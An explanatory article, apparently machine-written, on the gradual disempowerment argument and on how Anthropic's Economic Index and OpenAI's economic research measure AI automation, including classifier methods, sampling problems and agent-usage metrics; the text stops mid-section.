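# AI Companies' Economic Impact Tracking as a Response to Gradual Disempowerment

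## Gradual disempowerment and the companies' economic research programmes

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Six researchers set out the idea at length in January 2025. The following month Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, began publishing measurements of how people use Claude at work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already employed economists. Both companies now track the economic effects of their products and support outside research on them. This tracking might give early warning that people are losing influence, but it might also narrow the concern from influence to jobs and wages.

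The concern is an example of what researchers call structural AI risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any single misuse or malfunction. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse by people and accidents in which systems misbehave. Their counterexample was the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed account, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to widen the war even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in such cases, changing the behaviour of one person or firm would barely change the level of risk. They included labour displacement among the harms that AI could cause in this way.

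In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) later divided structural risks into causes already present in society, causes in the AI systems themselves, and harmful feedback loops. The disempowerment argument depends heavily on feedback loops.

### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures currently produce, on the whole, outcomes that people want. They call such systems "aligned", a word AI researchers normally use for AI systems that behave as people intend. They stress that nothing guarantees this alignment.

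People keep the economy, the state and culture aligned with human interests in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises without anyone having to intend it, because these systems need people. An economy that runs on human labour has to keep workers alive, trained and willing to work. A state that depends on taxes from wages benefits from a healthy and productive population, and it also needs people to staff its offices, police and army, any of whom can refuse an order. Culture has similarly depended on human minds, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it would soon die out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

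AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people indispensable for others, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could substitute for human labour and thought across most tasks. Firms have a reason to use AI when it does the same work for less money, and those that hold back may lose to competitors that don't. Ministries, newspapers and armies face similar choices. Each replacement can be sensible on its own, but together they leave institutions much less dependent on people.

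The reason explicit alignment should weaken too is less obvious. Consumers have influence only in proportion to what they can spend, and most people get their money from wages. Votes would keep their legal force, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes, labour or military service would risk less by ignoring them than governments do today.

Some incentives already work against people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make this worse. Suppose a company profits from a product that its customers would be better off without. Human staff pursue that profit imperfectly, and a few resign or talk to journalists. AI systems might pursue it more effectively, which would widen the gap between what the market rewards and what people want.

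The losses then reinforce one another. Companies can use economic power to obtain favourable policy, which gives them more economic power. Wealth also influences which stories spread in a culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Societies usually correct problems in one system through another. For example, legislatures regulate markets, and a free press scrutinises legislatures. If people's influence over all these systems declines at once, such corrections stop working. Kulveit and colleagues see the process ending with humanity unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and with no practical way to recover. They class this as an existential catastrophe, and their argument does not require any AI system to seize power.

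### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad disempowerment would be depends on whether it is relative or absolute, a distinction Kulveit and colleagues apply to the economy, culture and the state. People stay prosperous in absolute terms under relative disempowerment while their share of influence shrinks, but under absolute disempowerment they lose the means to look after themselves.

Suppose people control all spending in an economy of 100 units. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, most of it AI-run firms buying from one another, and people now spend 200. Their consumption has doubled, but their share of spending has fallen from 100% to 20%. Anyone deciding what to build next would mainly consider demand from the other 80%. Absolute disempowerment would follow if that demand raised the price of land, energy or food beyond what people could afford.

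In culture, relative disempowerment means that AI systems produce and circulate most of what people read and watch and people still enjoy it, whereas absolute disempowerment means that the culture has become harmful to them. Relatively disempowered citizens might live under a competent and generous state in which they have no real say, while absolutely disempowered citizens would have no protection from the state.

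Relative disempowerment is harder to measure because average income, consumption and even satisfaction could all rise while it was under way. A statistician would have to look at who holds what share of purchasing power, and which institutions would stop if people withdrew their work.

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format more for arguments than for new results, and it supports its case mostly with arguments. Nobody can test implicit alignment directly, since no state or economy has yet managed without people. A strong version of the idea also conflicts with the history of slave economies, which depended heavily on human labour and treated the labourers atrociously. This suggests that dependence gives people leverage only when they are free to withhold what others depend on.

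Another objection is that people who owned the AI systems, through shares or public funds, would keep an income after their wages had gone. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that ownership is a legal claim that the state has to enforce, and that it is also in doubt whether the state would still have reason to treat its citizens well. That reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend heavily on what happens to states. An AI company's data on how its customers use a chatbot are of little use for studying that.

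### The programmes and their stated aims

OpenAI's economic research predates the disempowerment paper. Until the autumn of 2024 it was part of AGI Readiness, a team that studied whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Miles Brundage led the team, and Pamela Mishkin led its economists.

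Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he reported that the economists were moving under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and that OpenAI was distributing the rest of AGI Readiness among other teams. He also thought that within years AI could make it easy to retire early at a high standard of living, provided that policy spread the gains fairly. In the near term, he worried about people who badly wanted work and could not get it. In the longer term, he worried that a naive move to a world without work risked "civilizational stagnation", which is fairly close to relative disempowerment, where people have ample incomes but are idle.

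The company described the economists' new team in more commercial terms. On 22 October, the day before Brundage's post, OpenAI (2024) introduced Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy who had coordinated semiconductor policy in the Biden White House. His research would cover growth and job creation, the economic effects of building AI infrastructure, longer-term labour trends and ways to help workers use AI. OpenAI hoped the research would inform policymakers and academics, help the company serve its developers, and help businesses "grow and compete".

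Meyer (2024), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, read the end of AGI Readiness as a further sign of the company's shifting focus on safety. Brundage drew no such conclusion about the economists. They left a team concerned with preparing for AGI and joined an office with a broader and more businesslike brief, but it is harder to say whether their questions changed as a result.

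That office released its first public product, an analysis of ChatGPT's effect on productivity, on 22 July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also announced a 12-month collaboration between Chatterji and two outside economists, Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, to develop a research agenda and metrics for AI's effect on jobs and productivity.

Anthropic had started with usage data. On 10 February 2025, it launched the Anthropic Economic Index to understand how AI affects labour markets and the economy over time (Anthropic, 2025). The accompanying paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), matched conversations with Claude to O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their component tasks. It also separated automation, in which the AI completes a task with little input beyond the request, from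 augmentation, in which the user works with the AI or learns from it. Handa and colleagues wrote that their method would give governments and civic groups "crucial lead time" to react as AI changes the way people work.

On 28 April, Anthropic (2025) announced an Economic Advisory Council of eight economists, including Tyler Cowen and Anton Korinek, to advise it on labour markets, growth and "broader socioeconomic systems" and to inform the Index's research agenda. Two more members joined on 9 May, including Pascual Restrepo, who studies how automation affects wages and inequality. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had urged historians and a wider range of social scientists to join the work on structural risk, noting that economics was already one of the few social sciences paying attention. A council of economists suits a study of labour markets, but it is narrow for the gradual disempowerment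 argument, which gives culture and the state as much weight as the economy.

The Economic Futures Program followed on 27 June 2025. Anthropic set it up to fund research, bring researchers and policymakers together over proposals, and expand the Index into a long-running dataset. In *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, Albergotti (2025) reported for *Semafor* that the launch came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, had answered that his company had seen "no evidence of this". So the public dispute around the programme concerned unemployment, and the research Anthropic first invited had a matching focus, covering job transitions, productivity, taxes, retraining and the safety net. The effort has since grown,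 and Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out plans for a $200 million fund.

In one of those founding questions, Anthropic asked how tax systems should adapt as AI changes the relative productivity of capital and labour, and how states could stay solvent. Kulveit and colleagues are interested in the same shift in revenue for another reason, which is that a state might stay solvent by taxing AI companies but would then need its citizens less.

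Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, combines the company's economists with the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI. Anthropic said the Institute would share publicly what the company was learning about the challenges of powerful AI and would hear from workers facing displacement. Korinek moved from the advisory council to the staff, on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how AI could reshape economic activity.

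Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May. In it, the company promised more detailed and more frequent data from the Index and wrote that it would "try to be an early warning signal for significant change and disruption".

### Disempowerment in the founding documents

The word "disempowerment" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of its chief economist or in its July 2025 post. It also does not appear in Anthropic's announcements of the Index, the council, the Economic Futures Program and the Institute, in the main text of the Index's founding paper, or in the Institute's agenda.

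The dates also rule out the possibility that Anthropic built its index simply in response to the paper. Handa and colleagues drew their main sample from conversations of 16 to 23 December 2024, weeks before Kulveit and colleagues published. Where the two are linked, outsiders have made the connection. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an unsigned and undated entry on a prototype website about research gaps, lists the Economic Index and the disempowerment paper side by side as resources for measuring human influence. The entry shows that someone considered the two related, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

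The history of the Index itself offers better evidence of a connection. Handa and colleagues credit Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, with proposing the idea and leading the design of its methods. Seven months before the launch, Tamkin (2024) gave a short talk, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, about AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and take actions for the user. He foresaw AI making the economy faster and more complex until people struggle to follow it, and he thought this could cause trouble even without misuse or misaligned models. He proposed studying human agency, or "who is in the driver's seat", by measuring when people delegate control to AI agents, how easily they can take it back, how fast their skills decay and whether institutions lock themselves in to particular tools.

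That is a structural worry, though not labelled as one, and it overlaps heavily with disempowerment. The overlap does not prove that the Index grew out of that worry. Tamkin described the idea as one his team had not yet actively worked on, and little of it appears in the founding paper. Handa and colleagues counted conversations in which a user hands over a whole task, but they did not measure whether the user could take the task back or what happened to the user's skills.

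The companies have since moved somewhat closer to discussing influence. In July 2025 OpenAI warned that AI could bring "greater concentration of wealth and power for the few". Anthropic named human agency among the things the Institute hoped AI would advance. Anthropic goes furthest in its agenda of May 2026, where it asks how much influence workers have over changes in their professions and whether their power can survive, how AI adoption affects labour's share of income, and whether deference to AI wears down critical thinking. Several of these questions match the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. But the promise of an early warning appears alongside the data on labour and usage, while the questions about agency and critical thinking are in a separate part of the agenda, on AI systems in the wild.

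So it is fair to call the tracking a response to structural risk in the broad 2019 sense, which included labour displacement, though that label comes from outside the companies. Calling it a response to gradual disempowerment goes beyond what either company said when it founded these programmes. The data could still help detect gradual disempowerment, even if the programmes were not designed for that purpose.

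Two questions remain. The first is whether the tracking can provide an early-warning indicator, a measure that changes long enough before the harm for someone to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues called for such indicators, and for a way to distinguish AI that augments human influence from AI that displaces it. Usage data could plausibly serve as an early warning. If people hold influence largely because others need their work, then a count of the tasks passing to AI comes close to measuring the loss of that influence, and it may change well before employment or tax revenue does.

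The tracking may also narrow the concern to jobs and wages and so overlook relative disempowerment, in which most people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If that happened, economists who watched only employment and pay could keep reporting good news.

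## How chat records become measures of automation

The Anthropic Economic Index starts from the text of conversations, most of which no employee will read. Claude makes most of the judgements that turn them into statistics. As an example, suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks Claude for a short program that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet. The program fails, so the bookkeeper pastes the error message into the chat. Claude sends a corrected version, which fails in a different way, and after two more rounds the program works.

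### From one conversation to a count

A conversation counts only if it is in the sample. For the first report, published in February 2025, Handa and colleagues sampled a million conversations from one week in December 2024. They used only Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so they would have excluded the bookkeeper's conversation if it had taken place on a business account bought by the firm.

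The analysis uses Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to study conversations without having people read them. For each conversation, Claude answers set questions, such as what task the user wants done. Clio then groups conversations with similar answers, and Claude describes each group. Claude has instructions to leave out private details in both steps. Clio also discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model deletes any description that still includes private information.

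In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups. They do not formally guarantee privacy, which is difficult to do for free-text descriptions. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, which is cheap enough for frequent tracking.

For the Index, Anthropic replaced Clio's own groups with tasks from the O*NET catalogue. A small model first screens for conversations that "possibly" involve an occupational task. Of the conversations that passed, 23% were not work. Handa and colleagues kept them because most still matched an occupational task, as planning your own diet resembles a dietitian's job. Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, described the screen more strictly in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), as keeping only conversations "that are actually about work".

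O*NET lists 19,530 tasks, too many to give the model at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree, with 12 broad tasks at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle. Claude starts at the top and picks the best match at each level. The bookkeeper's conversation would probably be assigned to a task such as modifying software to correct errors.

That task belongs to programming occupations, so the conversation counts toward programmers, not bookkeepers. When a task belongs to several occupations, the method divides the count equally among them. This is a sensible way to track tasks, but it doesn't show whose work is changing. A bookkeeper who writes programs with Claude may be taking work from a programmer, or doing something the firm would never have paid a programmer to do.

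### The five patterns and the automation share

Claude separately classifies how the user and the AI worked together, choosing whichever of five patterns appears most often in the conversation.

| Pattern | What the user does | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Hands over a whole task and adds little after the request | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly reports results back to Claude, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automation |
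| Task iteration | Refines Claude's output over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation or for knowledge rather than a finished product | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check or improve the user's own work | Augmentation |

The bookkeeper's conversation counts as automation, despite its many messages, because it is a feedback loop. If the bookkeeper had used those messages to ask for a different layout or a better way to handle refunds, the conversation would have been task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The classification depends less on the number of messages than on whether the user adds judgement or only passes on the computer's output.

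If no pattern fits, Claude answers "None", and its instructions encourage it to do so freely. Anthropic's documentation for the September 2025 data, in a copy on Baselight, leaves these conversations out when calculating the share:

automation share = (directive + feedback loop) ÷ (directive + feedback loop + task iteration + learning + validation)

In a sample with 30 directive conversations, 12 feedback loops, 55 conversations in the three augmentation patterns and 3 without a pattern, the automation share is 42 ÷ 97, or about 43%. If the total included the 3 conversations without a pattern, the share would be 42%.

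The final step is to add up the conversations. To protect privacy and reduce noise, Handa and colleagues dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users. Anthropic publishes the totals as open data, and a typical row contains little detail. For example, one row in the February 2026 release records 15 directive conversations in Andorra during one week.

### Results from February 2025 to June 2026

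In the first report, 43% of classified conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of use, though those occupations employ a far smaller share of workers. About 36% of occupations had some Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% had it in three quarters or more. Handa and colleagues took this as a sign that people were using AI for parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

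A second edition covered February and March 2025. The September edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), found that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the chat sample in eight months, and that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time.

Appel and colleagues proposed two main explanations. Better models might get more tasks right at the first attempt, or users might have learned to delegate. The first would put workers who do those tasks at greater risk of displacement, while the second could raise pay for the workers who adapt best. They added that the mix of users might also have changed, and the usage data were not enough to determine which explanation was correct.

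The September edition was also the first to cover the application programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to Claude without anyone typing in a chat window. About 77% of API traffic was automation, compared with about half of chat traffic. Higher automation through the API is unsurprising, because a program that sends thousands of requests rarely has a person reading every reply.

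The same edition also compared countries. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. Singapore scored 4.6 and India 0.27. People in countries with low scores were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of task involved. If a growing fraction of users came from such countries, the worldwide automation share could rise without anyone changing how they worked.

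Anthropic (2026) published the next edition on 15 January, using a million chat conversations and a million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025. Augmentation was again more common than automation in the chat conversations, and the share of directive conversations had dropped to 32%. The company thought new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still judged that the underlying trend was towards automation, but that the August figures had overstated its speed.

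| Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 41% | 56% | not covered |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |

The chat percentages in this table are calculated from a total that includes conversations without a pattern, so the first row shows 41% and 56% instead of the original report's 43% and 57%.

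The January edition also introduced five "primitives", by which Anthropic means simple measures that Claude produces by answering set questions about each conversation:

- Task complexity covers how long a person would need without AI, how long the task takes with it, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
- Skills covers whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompt and the reply.
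- Use case sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use.
- Autonomy rates from 1 to 5 how much of the decision-making the user leaves to Claude.
- Success is Claude's own assessment of whether it completed the task.

By these estimates, the average chat task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. Claude classified 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records as successful.

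Of the five measures, autonomy is the most interesting for the question of human influence because it differs from automation. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, so automation is high, but Claude has few decisions to make, so autonomy is low. In the results, API traffic was much more automated than chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Judging by the automation share alone would therefore wrongly suggest that people gave up more decisions in API traffic than in chat.

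Anthropic (2026) published the next edition on 24 March, using data from 5 to 12 February. Augmentation in the chat rose slightly, but so did the average autonomy that users granted, so the two measures again gave conflicting signs about automation. Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of winter holidays and an influx of more casual users.

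That edition also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users refined Claude's work more and delegated less, and their conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was still about four points after Anthropic controlled for task, model, country and type of use. These results count against the company's earlier supposition that experienced users would automate more. They also make the automation share harder to interpret as a warning, since a rise might mean only that many newcomers had arrived. However, the people who delegated most early on may have gotten poor results and left, in which case they would be missing from the comparison.

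In June 2026 Anthropic made larger changes to its method. It replaced the week-long samples with a small sample of conversations taken every day. It also began sorting what Claude produced into more than 30 categories. About 93% of conversations yielded an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Most results now combined data from chat and Cowork, a newer product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. Anthropic also compared autonomy between products and found it higher in Claude Code, its coding agent.

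The main text of the June edition gives no overall automation share. It uses the measure only to describe people who answered a new survey, so it doesn't show whether delegation had risen or fallen since February. The Index's online dashboard lists Anthropic's last update as 26 June 2026.

### Changes that break the comparison

The most awkward change is in the classifier, because Anthropic tends to use a newer Claude model for each edition. Appel and colleagues tested the effect by classifying their August 2025 conversations with two models. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 49% as automation, while the older Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45%. Directive use still rose with the older model, and across many kinds of occupation, so the increase was probably real. But the increase in automation from the first sample's 41% was only four percentage points with the older model, compared with eight with the newer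 one.

The fall between August and November 2025 was also four points, and Anthropic changed classifiers again in that period, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The company describes the effects of such changes as modest, which is fair for a gap as wide as the one between the chat and the API, but less reassuring for a four-point fall that is no larger than the difference between two classifiers.

The timing of a sample also affects its results. In the continuous data published in June, personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, and tax questions on 14 April were at eight times their average level in May. A week-long sample always includes a weekend, but it can easily coincide with a holiday or a deadline, and the first sample came from the week before Christmas. Continuous sampling should remove this problem in future, but it can't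 correct the earlier samples, so a difference between an earlier week-long sample and a newer month of data might be seasonal.

The records also differ between products. A chat record can include many rounds of conversation, while an API record contains one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, with nothing linking it to other requests. If the bookkeeper had used a program connected to the API, Anthropic would have seen separate requests and could not have told how much the bookkeeper contributed between them. Some API use that looks like automation may therefore be collaboration split across several records.

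### When work moves between products

Even a perfect classifier could give the wrong impression if people moved their work from one product to another. Suppose 450 of 1,000 chat sessions and 750 of 1,000 API sessions are automated. Then 300 automated chat sessions move to the API, perhaps because a better coding tool has come out there, and the API also gains 200 new automated sessions.

| | Chat | API | Both together |
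| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |
| After | 150 of 700 (21%) | 1,250 of 1,500 (83%) | 1,400 of 2,200 (64%) |

The number of automated sessions has grown by a sixth, and people have not taken any work back. But an observer who followed only the chat would see automation fall by more than half and might conclude that they had.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the chat and rose by 14% in the API, as coding moved to Claude Code. Anthropic noted that such a move might signal that the affected jobs will change sooner. Because coding was moving out of the chat data, the small rise in chat augmentation in February is poor evidence that people were delegating less.

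In the actual data, automation in the API fell sharply over the same three months, whereas the example would lead one to expect a rise. The reason is unclear, but part of it may be that Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, each recorded separately. If so, a change in the design of an Anthropic product could alter the statistics even if its users were working exactly as before.

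Tracking the combined share would fix this, but it can't be calculated from the published samples. For both the January and March editions, Anthropic drew a million records from each product, regardless of how much traffic each carried. Pooling the two samples gives the correct combined share only if the products carry equal traffic.

A warning system for disempowerment has to track how much work is passing to AI, and a share of a fixed-size sample can't show that. If total use doubled while the automation share fell from 49% to 45%, the number of automated sessions would still rise by more than 80%. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the totals private because, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged, competitors can learn about a firm's customers from usage data.

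### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI's closest equivalent, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), also appeared in September 2025. It used automated classifiers to sort messages by what the user wanted, drawing on about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. "Asking", which means looking for information or advice, accounted for 49% of messages. "Doing", which means requesting a piece of output or the completion of a task, accounted for 40% of all messages and 56% of work-related ones. The remaining 11% were "expressing", which means sharing thoughts or feelings without wanting information or a task done.

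OpenAI classifies requests by their purpose, while Anthropic classifies conversations by how the user and the model divide the work, so nobody can derive an automation share from OpenAI's figures. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise modify text the user had supplied. A request to improve a draft letter, for example, is "doing" in OpenAI's scheme. Anthropic might class the same exchange as validation, which is augmentation, or as directive, which is automation, if the user simply accepts the result.

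Asking is also broader than Anthropic's learning pattern because it includes advice on decisions. Someone who asks whether to accept a job offer delegates no task and still makes the final decision, but the answer may influence it. A count of delegated tasks would not include this influence.

Non-work messages grew from 53% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later, even though work use also grew. Work makes up a larger share of Claude chat conversations. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 46% of them as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. About a third of Claude conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, while programming made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages.

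These differences show that generalising from one company's customers to the whole economy is risky. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so its data are probably a better guide to how the public uses AI. Claude's data may be more informative about software development, where delegation has gone furthest. Neither sample includes people who use no AI, or employers who build on other companies' models.

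Much of the recorded use is not for work, which is another reason not to treat these records purely as labour statistics. The disempowerment argument also covers culture, and people's reading, beliefs and private decisions mostly lie outside their jobs. OpenAI's categories at least include this activity. Anthropic's original screen for occupational tasks filtered much of it out, though its later reports cover personal use.

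### Errors and missing context

Handa and colleagues checked Claude's labels by hand. Human raters agreed with the pattern Claude chose in 90.7% of 150 conversations. In another 150, they accepted the specific O*NET task in 86% and the broadest category in 95.3%. With samples that small, the true figure for patterns could easily be four or five points higher or lower. The conversations also came from users who had chosen to send Anthropic feedback, and may not be typical.

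How much an error rate of about 9% distorts the automation share depends on the direction of the errors. They cancel out in the total if Claude mistakes augmentation for automation as often as the reverse, but the share could be wrong by almost nine points if nearly all of them go one way. A steady bias would still leave the trend usable, but a new classifier could change the bias, which is another reason why changes of classifier matter so much.

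Estimates of Claude use are more reliable for broad occupational categories than for single occupations or tasks. Handa and colleagues repeated their analysis with a separate sample, matching groups of similar conversations to O*NET tasks instead of matching each conversation. The two methods agreed closely for broad categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Many O*NET tasks are near-duplicates, which explains part of the disagreement. It seems safe to say that coding dominates Claude use, but a small change in one task should carry little weight.

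Anthropic checked the newer primitives less strictly. It compared them with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of chat transcripts, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. It aimed only for "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually indicate more of the thing being measured. The success measure is also weak because Claude is grading Claude's own work, and has no way to check whether the bookkeeper's program later put the wrong totals in the accounts.

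Handa and colleagues point out that users may edit Claude's answers outside the chat, so some conversations classed as automation may really be collaborations. The true augmentation share may therefore be higher than they reported. Improving the classifier would not solve this problem, because the chat records don't include those edits.

The opposite error is also possible. If the bookkeeper's program works, it may copy invoice totals every week for years without another message to Claude. The Index would record only one feedback loop, classed as programmers' work, even though the program had taken over a regular part of the bookkeeper's job.

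## How work delegated to AI agents is measured

The bookkeeper's program is a small example of a problem that grows with AI agents, because one short request to an agent can start hours of work. Suppose the bookkeeper tells one agent to match 400 invoices against the bank statements and, while it runs, tells a second to write reminders to customers who haven't paid. A colleague asks a chatbot ten quick questions about tax, each in a separate conversation. In a count of conversations, the bookkeeper has two and the colleague has ten, so the colleague appears to use AI five times as much.

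The automation share has the same weakness, because a session that saves a minute counts as much as one that saves two days. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (June 2026) warn that counts of users, chats and messages may become less informative as agents spread. Anthropic wrote the same month that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". OpenAI and Anthropic now publish other measures.

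### Five measures of delegated work

The figures in the last column are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | The bookkeeper's two requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens | The amount of text the model generates, in units of about three quarters of a word | 60,000 |
| Estimated human time | How long an experienced person would need without AI | 9 hours |
| Agent running time | How long the agents work, added up across agents | 50 + 20 = 70 minutes |
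| Concurrency | The largest number of agents running at once | 2 |
| Autonomy score | How much of the decision-making the user leaves to the AI, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") | 4 |

Tokens, running time and concurrency come from the company's logs, though researchers still have to set some counting rules. Johnston and colleagues include pauses of up to 30 minutes in running time but exclude longer ones, which usually mean the agent is waiting for its user. They count two agents as concurrent if their work overlaps by more than 30 seconds. Human time and autonomy are not logged, so a model has to estimate them from the session's text.

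The measures can also conflict, and only the autonomy score is directly about who makes the decisions. Even if the bookkeeper handed over the same work, a faster model would shorten the running time and a wordier one would raise the token count.

### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a tool for programmers, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Johnston and colleagues compared individual users (personal accounts), organisational users (business or enterprise accounts) and OpenAI's own staff.

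| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The figures describe the weeks before 11 June 2026. The token shares cover only Codex and ChatGPT, so the 99.8% means that Codex produced almost all the text OpenAI's staff generated with the two products. It is not the share of their work that AI did, because the total excludes anything people wrote or decided themselves.

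A few heavy users also have a large effect on token shares. Fewer than 1% of individual users tried Codex in those weeks, yet Codex produced 16.5% of that group's tokens. On average, these Codex users must have generated at least about 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. Similarly, Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens generated by engineers at outside organisations, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. The lower figure is the better guide to how many people have changed the way they work.

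In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their tokens with Codex. The share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. Better models could explain the rise, but so could the training sessions OpenAI was running at the time. A statistic published every few months would show a change this fast only after most of it had happened.

To measure task size, Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete users' requests. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share with at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

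This is the study's best evidence that people are handing over larger pieces of work, but it has several weaknesses. The sample is only 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston and colleagues report validation metrics for the estimates, but OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". The estimate also measures the work requested rather than the work completed, so a request for a complete accounting system counts as months of human work whether or not Codex delivers one.

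The statistic can rise even if requests stay the same size, because it counts people who made at least one large request in a month. Suppose 1% of requests represent more than eight hours of work. Someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that large, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Part of the twelvefold rise could therefore come from people using Codex more often. More frequent use probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the share of people making eight-hour requests grew much faster than the share making one-hour requests. Still, the share of requests above each threshold would be a cleaner measure.

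Other classifiers sort users by the kind of work they do. To check one of them, Johnston and colleagues compared its labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier labelled more than 90% of the engineers as developers and more than 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. For another classifier, which sorts job titles into categories, they published the five most common titles in each category, which can expose obvious mistakes but doesn't give an error rate. Most of the titles look correctly placed, but "working student", usually a company's part-time employee, appears under education and academic roles.

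Codex's running time varied widely among users. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had it working for 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, the median user still ran Codex only occasionally. An average across all users would hide these differences. A small group could delegate a great deal of work while most people kept working much as before.

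### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat and Cowork products to test whether people give agents more autonomy simply because they use them for different tasks.

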